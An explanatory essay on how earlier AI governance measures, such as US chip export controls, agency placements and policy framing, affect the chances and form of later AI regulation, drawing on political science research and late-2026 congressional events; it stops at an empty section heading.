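# How AI governance measures shape later regulation

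## How can one rule change what later rules are possible?

AI governance is the set of laws, agencies, standards and voluntary commitments through which governments and companies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. A rule restrains some conduct directly, and it can also make later rules easier or harder to adopt. Political scientists and legal scholars have studied this second effect in fields from pensions to gun control.

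Computer chips are a recent example. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to certain high-end chips "used in military applications". A later bill, the US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would require exporters to equip such chips with a way to verify their location. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to put a version of that bill into the annual defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed it.

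The 2022 controls may have helped cause the tracking proposal, or both may have come from the same worry about China. Telling these two explanations apart requires some vocabulary and a test.

### What a first rule can change

A measure is any governance step, binding or voluntary, such as a law, an executive order, an export control, a threshold, a standard or a new agency. A simple example is England's plastic bag charge, which from October 2015 required large shops to charge customers five pence for each single-use bag. *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior and Increased Support* (Thomas, Sautkina and colleagues, 2019) reports surveys taken one month before the charge began, one month after and six months after. Support for the charge rose across age, gender and income groups, and a rise in a person's support predicted greater support for other charges on plastic waste, such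 as an extra five pence on each plastic water bottle.

Suppose that a government later thinks about such a bottle charge. The bag charge could have affected its prospects in several ways.

An earlier rule could have changed the agenda, the set of problems and proposals that officials are seriously considering at a given time. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) points out that limits on attention and resources keep most problems off the agenda, and that governments never adopt some of the policies that reach it. If a rule leads ministers to spend a meeting on bottles when they otherwise never would have, it has changed the agenda, even if they decide to do nothing.

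A frame is a way of describing an issue that can define the problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy (Entman 1993, *Framing*). Entman cites survey research in which most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, but most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Bottle waste can be framed as the fault of customers who throw things away, which suits a charge at the till, or of manufacturers who make too much packaging, which suits a duty on manufacturers. A successful bag charge might make the first frame the familiar one, and so favour a bottle charge over a duty on manufacturers without making bottle policy in general any more likely.

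The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without seeming extreme. It is named after Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. A politician who backs a policy outside the window risks losing popular support. An idea can be inside the window for years without being on the agenda, because no official is working on it. The window can also move without any new measure. Joseph Lehman, the think tank's president, cites the COVID panic, which abruptly widened what the public would accept from government.

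These three terms describe the state of politics at one moment. The next two describe processes over time.

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on the interests, beliefs and institutions that shape later policy. After a charge on bags, for example, shoppers who have found it easy to carry their own may expect a bottle charge to be painless too. Firms that sell reusable bags may lobby for more charges, and an office that already checks shops' records could check a second charge at little cost. Feedback can also be self-undermining, which means that a policy erodes its own support. If shoppers come to resent the bag charge and blame the party that introduced it, support falls for both that charge and the bottle charge.

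Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make some later choices easier and others harder, so that changing course becomes more difficult. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, notes that many writers use the term to mean only that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything. Pierson argues for a narrower sense, in which each step in one direction makes another step in the same direction more likely, and illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of red is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 on the second if the first was red, and 3/4 on the third if both were red. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw changes the share of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share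 settles down, but nobody could have predicted its final level at the start, because the early draws were largely luck.

For the bag charge, path dependence would mean that returning to free bags gets harder each year, as shops adapt their tills and shoppers collect reusable bags. Path dependence, in Pierson's sense, is narrower than policy feedback because it only entrenches a policy, while feedback can also weaken one.

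### A few terms from AI regulation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model loses this label as better ones appear, so lawmakers who need a fixed threshold have often used training compute instead, which is the total amount of calculation used to train a model.

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. If 10,000 chips each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 100 days, the total is about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, and measures the speed of a chip, not the size of a training run.)

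An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of these operations in parallel. The law uses lists to define which chips count. According to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a note on the 2022 rules by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the bureau created two new categories, 3A090 for certain high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A June 2026 version of the tracking proposal, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), excludes chips that companies neither design nor market for AI data centres.

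An export control requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Officials can grant the licence, so a control need not be a ban. The 2022 rules set a presumption of denial for supplies to Chinese-owned advanced chip factories in China, and case-by-case review for factories there owned by multinationals.

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A federal AI statute in the United States can leave the states free to go further, or it can bar them from regulating the same matters. If it bars them, that one statute rules out many possible later state laws.

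### When a later rule counts as an effect

A downstream effect is the difference a first measure makes to the chance or the form of a later one, compared with what would have happened without it. Call the first measure A and the later one B. For the chance of B, the effect is

P(B given A) − P(B given not A)

where P stands for probability. If a bottle charge had a 30% chance of adoption in a country with a bag charge and would have had a 10% chance in the same country without one, the effect would be 20 percentage points. The figure can be negative. A mild rule may satisfy the public demand for action and so make a strict one less likely.

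The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) used nearly the same test for slippery slopes in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. He counts any case in which a decision A that someone might favour ends up "materially increasing the probability that others will bring about decision B", which that person opposes. A does not have to imply B logically or win over most people. Winning over a minority is enough if that minority holds the swing votes. Downstream effects are a wider class, since they also include later measures that everyone who backed A welcomes, and measures that A makes less likely.

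The formula rests on the idea that causes change the probabilities of their effects, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) treats as central to a family of theories. But two things can also occur together because a third causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's common cause principle* (2010) gives the example of two geysers, about a mile apart, that erupt irregularly but almost always at the same time. Anyone who saw this would suspect a common underground source before concluding that one geyser sets off the other.

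In politics, the common source may be an accident, a scandal or a sudden jump in what AI can do. Suppose that 50 out of 100 countries suffer a serious AI accident, which makes their governments much more likely to adopt both a reporting duty (A) and a licensing scheme (B). Suppose also that A has no influence on B.

| | Adopted A | Of these, adopted B | Did not adopt A | Of these, adopted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
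| 50 countries with an accident | 40 | 24 (60%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| 50 countries without one | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| All 100 countries | 50 | 25 (50%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |

The two rows above the bottom one show that the reporting duty has zero effect. The bottom row alone could suggest an effect of 30 percentage points, because B occurs in 50% of the countries with A and 20% of those without. "Without A" therefore has to mean the same country, after the same accident, with the first measure left out. Even if B usually comes after A, that doesn't show what would have happened without A.

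In the chip case, the obvious common cause is concern in Washington about China's military use of AI, which was the bureau's stated reason in 2022 and persists. There are also more immediate causes. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* links the bill to a congressional report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and describes recent prosecutions for smuggling. Eastland connects Congress's tougher mood to a scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, whose chief executive briefly resigned in November 2026. A year earlier, Nvidia had led successful lobbying to remove a different chip bill from the defence package. Export controls on chips were in force in both years, so their existence alone cannot explain why Congress was readier to act in 2026.

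Smuggling, unlike the scandal, is a link between the first measure and the second rather than a rival explanation, because sending a chip to China is smuggling only if a control forbids it. The wording of the proposals supports this. The Senate bill takes its scope from the categories 3A090 and 4A090, and the House version would use tracking to verify whether anyone has "illegally diverted" a chip. It seems safe to conclude that the controls shaped the form of the tracking proposal. It is much less clear whether they made some further restriction on China's access to computing power more likely, because the same concern could have led Congress to one anyway.

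The opposite mistake is to treat the later law, B, as inevitable. Volokh observes that once a law exists, people easily assume powerful social forces made it certain, even though an earlier decision may have led to it.

Nobody can observe the world in which A did not happen, so the second probability in the formula is always an estimate. The best evidence usually comes from comparing countries. Thomas and colleagues also surveyed people in Wales and Scotland, which already had bag charges, to check whether attitudes were shifting across Britain for some unrelated reason. Their result is still limited, because they measured what people thought of hypothetical charges, not whether any government adopted one. The same people's support for the bag charge and for the other charges could also have a common cause, such as their growing dislike of waste. Where no comparable country exists, researchers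 have to rely on weaker evidence: whether anyone was proposing B before A, whether B borrows A's definitions or agencies, and what reasons people gave for voting for B.

### Four questions for each case

Claims about downstream effects come from many fields and rest on very uneven evidence. The same four questions apply to all of them.

1. What was the first measure for? If its authors already intended the later one, the two may be stages of a single plan, and the plan is then a common cause of both.
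2. What came later? A bill that a senator has introduced, a bill that a committee has approved and a law in force are different outcomes, and a first measure may help with one and not the next. The form of the later measure matters as well as its existence.
3. By which mechanism? There should be some identifiable change in between, for example in how officials describe the problem, which institution handles it, who gains or loses, or what the next step costs.
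4. What would probably have happened otherwise? This is the hardest of the four, and often the honest answer is a range, or a judgement that the first measure affected the form of the later one but not clearly its chance.

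## How do issues reach the political agenda, and what does an existing measure change?

Between 1960 and 1993, American political scientists published four accounts of how problems get onto the political agenda that researchers still rely on. In each account, earlier rules could affect what gets onto the agenda, but at a different point in the process.

### Who joins a conflict, and what nobody raises

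In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a fight that draws a crowd. The result depends more on which bystanders join in than on the strength of the two people who started it, so the losing side has a reason to bring in more people and the winning side to keep the matter private. Schattschneider called the range of people involved the scope of conflict.

An existing measure can widen this scope by informing people who would otherwise have stayed out. If a law makes AI companies publish their safety incidents, journalists, insurers and rival firms learn of problems that used to be known only inside the company. A measure can narrow the scope too, for instance by giving a question to an expert panel that meets in private.

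The US Senate's first large effort on AI was mostly private. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums", where senators met technology executives and other guests without the press or the public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who had objected to the format at the time, argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the secrecy contributed to the failure of later AI bills, because few outsiders understood the proposals or saw a need to act. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and it is hard to know whether open hearings would have kept them negotiating.

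Some issues are never openly disputed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this point in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), when many researchers measured power by recording who won open decisions. They described a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal or standing alone. There is no vote, so a record of votes would not show the power that kept the professor quiet. Bachrach and Baratz later called such outcomes nondecisions.

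An existing measure can help keep an issue off the political agenda, an outcome known as a nondecision. Officials can answer a complaint by pointing to a law that already covers the subject, even if only weakly, and an agency with a narrow remit can reject the complaint as another body's responsibility.

Silence on an issue is hard to interpret because it can have many causes, including a lack of interest. Matthew Crenson addressed this problem in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949, while Gary, where a single company dominated the economy, waited until 1962. The company had done little openly to stop an ordinance, but its reputation for power seems to have been enough to delay one.

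### Problems, solutions and windows

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on about 250 interviews with people in and around the US federal government working mainly on health and transport. Kingdon described three largely independent "streams" of activity.

In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem that needs action. Statistics, a sudden event such as a plane crash, or feedback from existing programmes can persuade them. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals for years, whether or not a politician has asked for them. The proposals that survive tend to look workable and affordable, and to fit the values of the people who would adopt them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and changes of government.

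A policy window is a short period when an advocate can bring together a problem that has attention, a proposal that is ready and politicians who are willing to act. It can close because attention moves on, key officials leave, or politicians feel they have dealt with the problem by passing something.

Events in Washington in late 2026 fit this description well. The bill to track AI chips dates from 2025, long before the scandal at Nvidia. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers revised and circulated text from that bill and three other chip bills when the scandal broke. The November elections also gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes this as a new opportunity for AI rules, though President Trump,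 who can veto bills, has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

An existing measure can enter Kingdon's account at several points, most directly through feedback, because a rule often generates records that nobody would otherwise have kept. On 19 November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released export licensing records. Lau and colleagues report that these showed the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Critics could cite that number only because exporters needed licences.

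A measure can also supply the policy stream with a ready-made solution. Drafters can copy its definitions, as the chip-tracking bill does with the export control categories, and can argue that the approach is workable because an agency already uses it. If the measure has an expiry date or must be passed again every year, like the defence authorisation, it creates a predictable policy window.

Kingdon also described spillovers, in which success on one subject opens a window for a similar one. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, then trucking and railways in 1980. The first law gave reformers a precedent and a coalition that had already won. However, high inflation and economists' criticism of regulation were also pushing Congress to deregulate all three industries, so we cannot infer from the sequence alone how much the airline law contributed.

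In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff applied Kingdon's categories to early US policy on AI. Schiff read the 63 documents that the federal government had listed as its key AI strategy papers for 2016 to 2020. They total about 2,300 pages, and Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and frames in them.

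Almost all the documents used an ethical frame (57, against 59 that used an innovation frame and 37 that used a geopolitical one). But Schiff found that innovation was the frame used most often in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. Nearly 96% of the events the documents cited concerned matters such as technical advances, industry adoption or military rivalry. The documents rarely mentioned scandals over biased facial recognition or self-driving car crashes, even though the press covered them widely.

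Schiff offers some possible explanations. Officials could imagine technical fixes for privacy but not for inequality, and US policymakers would not accept sweeping social reform. Agencies also interpreted broad ethical goals in terms of their existing work. The road safety agency, for example, was comfortable addressing the safety and cybersecurity of automated vehicles but had no tools for addressing inequality.

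Earlier measures probably contributed to this too. Agencies wrote many of the documents in response to executive orders and the American AI Initiative, a 2019 federal strategy. An order titled "Maintaining American Leadership" in AI was likely to lead agencies to write about leadership. Schiff did not test what they would have written without these measures, and many might have stressed innovation anyway. The study is also limited because one person did all the labelling, nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, and they end in 2020, before current AI systems existed.

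### New images of an old issue

Kingdon's windows open and close within months or a few years. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), studied whole decades and found long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. During the stable periods, a small group of officials and companies often controls an issue. A favourable policy image (the common way of understanding the issue) protects the group, as does a venue that outsiders cannot easily enter.

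Their best-known case is civilian nuclear power. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of both chambers to oversee it. For two decades most Americans who thought about nuclear power associated it with progress and cheap electricity. From the late 1960s critics drew attention to accidents and waste, and took their case to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Each new venue brought the criticism more publicity, which drew in other venues. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

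A wave of public enthusiasm for a policy creates agencies and committees that go on running it long after the public has lost interest. Critics may later be able to challenge the policy using a law passed for some other purpose. For example, the National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major decisions. In 1971 a federal appeals court relied on it to make the Atomic Energy Commission change how it reviewed new reactors.

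If a new image of an issue can upset an old arrangement, it matters whose image politicians adopt. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined this for AI using 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to sort these texts by frame.

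Schiff then used two kinds of time-series model. The ARIMA models related one group's messages to another's in the same week, while accounting for a series' own trend and momentum. Vector autoregression predicted each group's messages from those of all three groups in the previous two weeks. The table gives the ARIMA results for a one-standard-deviation rise in public messages. The p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least that large if there were really none.

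| Frame | Usual messages from Congress per week | Extra messages | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

In the opposite direction, a similar rise in messages from Congress was associated with only 2.4% more public messages. The second kind of model gave broadly similar results, with public attention accounting for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

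In these years, the share of Congress's AI messages that used an ethical frame rose from almost none to about half, while the share among the general public on Twitter rose only from 5–6% to 8%. The shift in Congress therefore probably did not come from the public on Twitter. Academics and campaign groups are plausible sources, but Schiff did not measure them separately.

I would not read the ethics row as proof that the public had no influence there. Congress produced only about two such messages a week, so the model could easily miss a real effect of moderate size. People who post with the hashtag #AI are also unlikely to resemble voters as a whole, and Schiff warns that an outside event could have influenced both groups at once. The models also don't include laws or executive orders, so they cannot show whether a measure changed how anyone framed the issue.

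### Committees that defend their territory

Committees do much of the detailed work on bills in the US Congress, and each has a jurisdiction that its members value. The choice of which agency houses a programme can therefore determine which committee later handles the subject. Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) lists the National Institute of Standards and Technology among the agencies that the Senate Commerce Committee oversees. The government placed its AI Safety Institute inside that agency in 2023, which strengthened the committee's claim to AI. The committee later advanced bills that would have given the institute a basis in law.

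Other committees could also take up AI. The House Science Committee oversees most federal research, and its likely next chair, Zoe Lofgren, named AI as one of three priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. In June 2026, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation, the Miami Herald reported.

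Several senators wanted a new committee on AI. In September 2026, Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After the elections, Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) put the same idea to both candidates for Senate majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, writing that it could "complement the work of our other relevant committees". Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers, but his plan would also empower the existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*).

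Committee leaders who would lose jurisdiction were less enthusiastic. Ted Cruz, who chairs Senate Commerce until January, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details. Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labour committee, did not immediately endorse the idea. In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, had not stated a position.

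This is roughly what Baumgartner and Jones would predict, but the evidence is uneven. Only the House report gives protecting jurisdiction as a motive, and that report is second-hand. Wyden and Sanders may simply have wanted more information. Cruz also hoped for bipartisan agreement on catastrophic risk, so a committee can defend its jurisdiction without opposing new AI rules.

It is also unclear which outcome would lead to more regulation. Many select committees can hold hearings but cannot send bills to the floor, so a new one might bring publicity without legislation. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to the floor, but for years it protected the industry it oversaw. The House will decide its own committee arrangements when it adopts its rules in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

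### Choosing which argument AI belongs to

Besides committees, advocates can choose among policy subsystems, the looser networks of officials, lobbies and familiar arguments around fields such as insurance or policing. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), use the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching a new issue to whichever subsystem offers the best political prospects. They studied US state legislatures, which passed AI laws well before Congress did. Some in Washington later tried to override those state laws.

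The four case studies cover laws passed between 2019 and 2022. The first is an Idaho law on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters began by warning of racial bias, and opponents denied that there was any. The sponsor, a Republican, then dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, and stressed transparency instead. The bill passed unanimously.

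An existing programme helped the bill. When a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme, legislators who had opposed the bill became interested. The subject widened from criminal justice to government use of AI in general, on which the parties had no fixed positions. The trade association for bail insurers helped to draft the bill, because software that leads courts to release more people without bail threatens the insurers' business.

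Two Colorado bills show how the choice of subsystem can affect the politics of AI regulation. A 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing passed with some Republican support. All six academics who testified supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it. Combining schools with policing seems to have made legislators less likely to follow their usual party positions on crime, though the different mix of witnesses could also explain the Republican support.

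Of the four, Illinois comes closest to a test of downstream effects. In 2019 it passed a law, with support from both parties, requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. In 2021 legislators amended the law so that employers who rely only on AI to choose whom to interview in person must report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. This time, some Republicans voted against it.

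The later measure amended the 2019 law, so the law clearly affected its form. It is harder to judge whether the law made the reporting duty more likely, because concern about bias in hiring was growing anyway. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the two parties may have supported the 2019 law for opposite reasons. Democrats could see a notice requirement as a first step, while Republicans could see it as a light rule that implied approval of AI in hiring and might prevent stricter ones. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notice alone would give employers cover.

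The researchers also surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, after a field experiment on how state legislators respond to messages about AI. They emailed 7,355 legislators and got 129 responses, from 44 states. Sixty-five percent of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about methods: 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

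The response rate was about 2%, so these percentages are weak evidence about legislators in general. The respondents resembled the full population in sex and length of service, though 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may well care more about it than their colleagues do. The case studies also cover only bills that passed, so they leave out any that failed because of party conflict.

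Jacobson and colleagues argue that opportunities for bipartisan action have narrowed since 2022, as AI became attached to issues that already divide the parties, developers' lobbying became more organised, and proposals moved from requiring notices to imposing stronger duties. Their argument rests mainly on the Illinois case and later events, because a single survey cannot show a trend. Some events of late 2026 run counter to this argument, including a bipartisan push for tighter chip controls and a new House caucus on AI safety with members from both parties, both reported by Lau and colleagues.

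### What the theories cannot predict

None of the four accounts can be used to predict when a window will open, except where the calendar sets the date. Anyone could have predicted that the elections of November 2026 might change Congress's priorities, but nobody could have used Kingdon's streams to predict that the head of Nvidia would resign nine days later. Baumgartner and Jones expect many small changes and a few very large ones, but their theory does not predict when the next large one will happen or what direction it will take. Schattschneider expects the losing side to try to draw in a crowd, but his theory does not predict whether the crowd will come or whose side it will take.

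The theories are also easy to fit to events afterwards. Once a law has passed, a writer can always find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician, and say that the streams met. A more demanding test would start with the first measure, list what it might supply (data, a definition, a deadline or a committee's claim to the issue), and then check whether later advocates used any of it.

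## Does the way AI is described change which rules people accept?

Researchers use the word "framing" for two things. Equivalence framing means putting the same facts in different words. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the students who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. Other students read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Of these students, 22% chose the certain option.

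Emphasis framing makes different considerations prominent, as in the survey questions about AIDS that Entman cites. A voter who has just read about AI and jobs has learned something different from one who has just read about AI and China, so the two can reasonably prefer different rules. Most political argument about AI uses emphasis framing.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing equivalence framing for AI. The researchers gave 815 people in the United States seven or eight pages of articles about AI, written either in human-like language, such as "how they think", or in neutral terms, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it and how well safety testing works. The wording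 made little or no difference to their answers.

A separate group's views changed substantially after they read articles that warned of catastrophe. Those articles contained new claims and arguments, so the result shows that reading a few articles in one sitting can change people's views about AI, but not that framing alone can. Hou and colleagues also do not rule out that human-like language has an effect over years of exposure.

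### Five descriptions and the rules that fit them

An emphasis frame can affect regulation by making some remedies seem natural and others irrelevant. Schiff notes that people who describe AI as a source of growth typically call for research funding, training and coordination between government, industry and universities, while those who stress ethics are more likely to want strict regulation. The table adds three common descriptions, with one actual measure for each.

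| AI described as | Remedy that fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A security threat | Keeping the technology from rivals | US export controls on advanced chips (2022) |
| A source of growth | Light, uniform rules and public investment | US executive order seeking a single national standard (December 2025) |
| An ethical problem | Audits, notices and ways to challenge decisions | New York City's Local Law 144 (2021), which requires yearly bias audits of hiring software |
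| A danger to children | Special duties towards minors | California's SB 243 (2025), under which companion chatbots must remind known minors to take a break every three hours |
| An unsafe product | Checks before sale | The EU's AI Act (2024), which will require makers of high-risk systems to show that they conform to set requirements |

The choice of description can have legal consequences. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the White House followed the 2025 order with a framework of "minimally burdensome" policies that would preempt state AI laws. But the order directed officials not to propose preempting state laws on child safety. A state that wants to regulate chatbots therefore has a reason to present its bill as protecting children, even if it also wants to protect adults.

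The table does not show that the descriptions caused the rules. Existing rules can also shape the descriptions, because officials tend to describe a problem in terms of the powers they already have. A bureau that can only restrict exports is likely to talk about rivals abroad. Governments can also change a description to match a new policy, as the Trump administration did in 2025 when it removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute.

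### What the word "security" does

International relations scholars have a theory about the first row of the table. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security issue through a process they called securitisation. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence and calls for emergency action. If the relevant audience accepts this, it tolerates measures it would normally resist, such as secrecy, limits on rights or decisions without the usual debate. If not, the speaker has made only what they called a securitising move.

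Two securitising moves are common in arguments about AI. One presents China as a threat to the United States. The other presents AI itself as a threat to humanity, as in the 2023 statement by AI scientists and company heads that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The two moves can support opposite policies. Fear of losing a race to China is a reason to restrict rivals but also to avoid slowing American companies, while fear of extinction is a reason to slow everyone and perhaps to cooperate with China. So when politicians call AI a security issue, we also need to know who or what they think is in danger.

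Security framing can also move decisions to other institutions. Schiff points out that frames can change who seems to have a stake in an issue, who counts as an expert on it and even who has formal authority. The Commerce Department was able to issue its 2022 chip controls before asking for public comment because US law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to consult first.

However, Congress wrote that exemption for export controls in general, and using it did not require persuading an audience that AI was an emergency. This better fits a rival account by the political scientist Didier Bigo and others, who argue that security policy grows mainly out of the routines of police, border and military agencies and depends less on dramatic speeches. Such an agency can take over an issue gradually, with little public argument.

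It is also unclear which audience matters. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the controls partly to a belief in Washington that the first country to build human-level AI would gain an irreversible advantage. Voters may find security arguments less persuasive than officials do. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters that described government oversight of AI in several ways and usually paired each proposal with the strongest objection to it. Support ranged from 78% down to 59%, and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. The institute favours regulation, and the proposals may have differed in substance as well as wording, so the gap of 19 percentage points is not a reliable measure of the effect of framing.

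### Frames in the Senate's hearings

Between 2023 and 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six public hearings on AI oversight. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, grouped the statements of witnesses and senators into themes and found that industry witnesses often put forward three ideas that senators then adopted: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are defending American values against China.

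Leach argues that each idea made some remedies look unreasonable. A senior scientist at Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." IBM's representative recommended "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Another executive warned against copying China's state-driven approach.

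The paper is useful evidence of how senators and witnesses talked, but weaker evidence of the effects of that talk. Leach chose representative quotations and did not count how often each idea came up. The paper describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but its own list of 21 witnesses gives only eight of them that label alone. Senators may also have held these ideas before hearing the witnesses.

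In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Blumenthal and the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed that an independent body license companies that develop advanced general-purpose AI. Their plan was far stricter than what IBM had recommended, but Congress did not adopt it. Talk of inevitability may have helped keep a pause off the agenda, but it did not stop the same senators from proposing strong regulation.

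### Getting legislators' attention

Before a frame can change a law, legislators have to notice the issue, people have to form beliefs about it, some of them have to support a particular rule, and enough of those supporters have to act. Experiments on AI frames usually measure one or two of these steps, not whether a law changes.

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, studied legislators' attention. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and invite them to a webinar. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails, which paired one of three kinds of content (a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or basic background on the think tank) with one of two frames (economic and geopolitical, or social and ethical). One story was about growing competition with China, and another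 was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match.

The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link to the material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the background emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, a difference too small to matter. These increases are relative, so if 100 offices had responded to the background email, about 134 would have responded to a story sent to the same number of offices. Schiff and Schiff found that the ethical and economic frames did equally well, and that this did not differ by party. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded more.

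One strength of the experiment is that it tested real legislative offices that did not know they were in a study. Stories have also worked on other topics. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five trials of emails about substance use. In the first two, a personal story led more legislators to click on a fact sheet.

But clicking a link takes little commitment, and a staff member may have done it. The background email linked only to the think tank's website, so some of the increase may have occurred because the other emails offered something more interesting to open. The equal results for the two frames show that legislators in 2021 were willing to read about either, but not which frame would have led to more bills or stricter ones. Ethical language was already common in federal AI strategy by then, but Schiff found that it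 often didn't lead to specific policies.

### Does fear of extinction distract from present harms?

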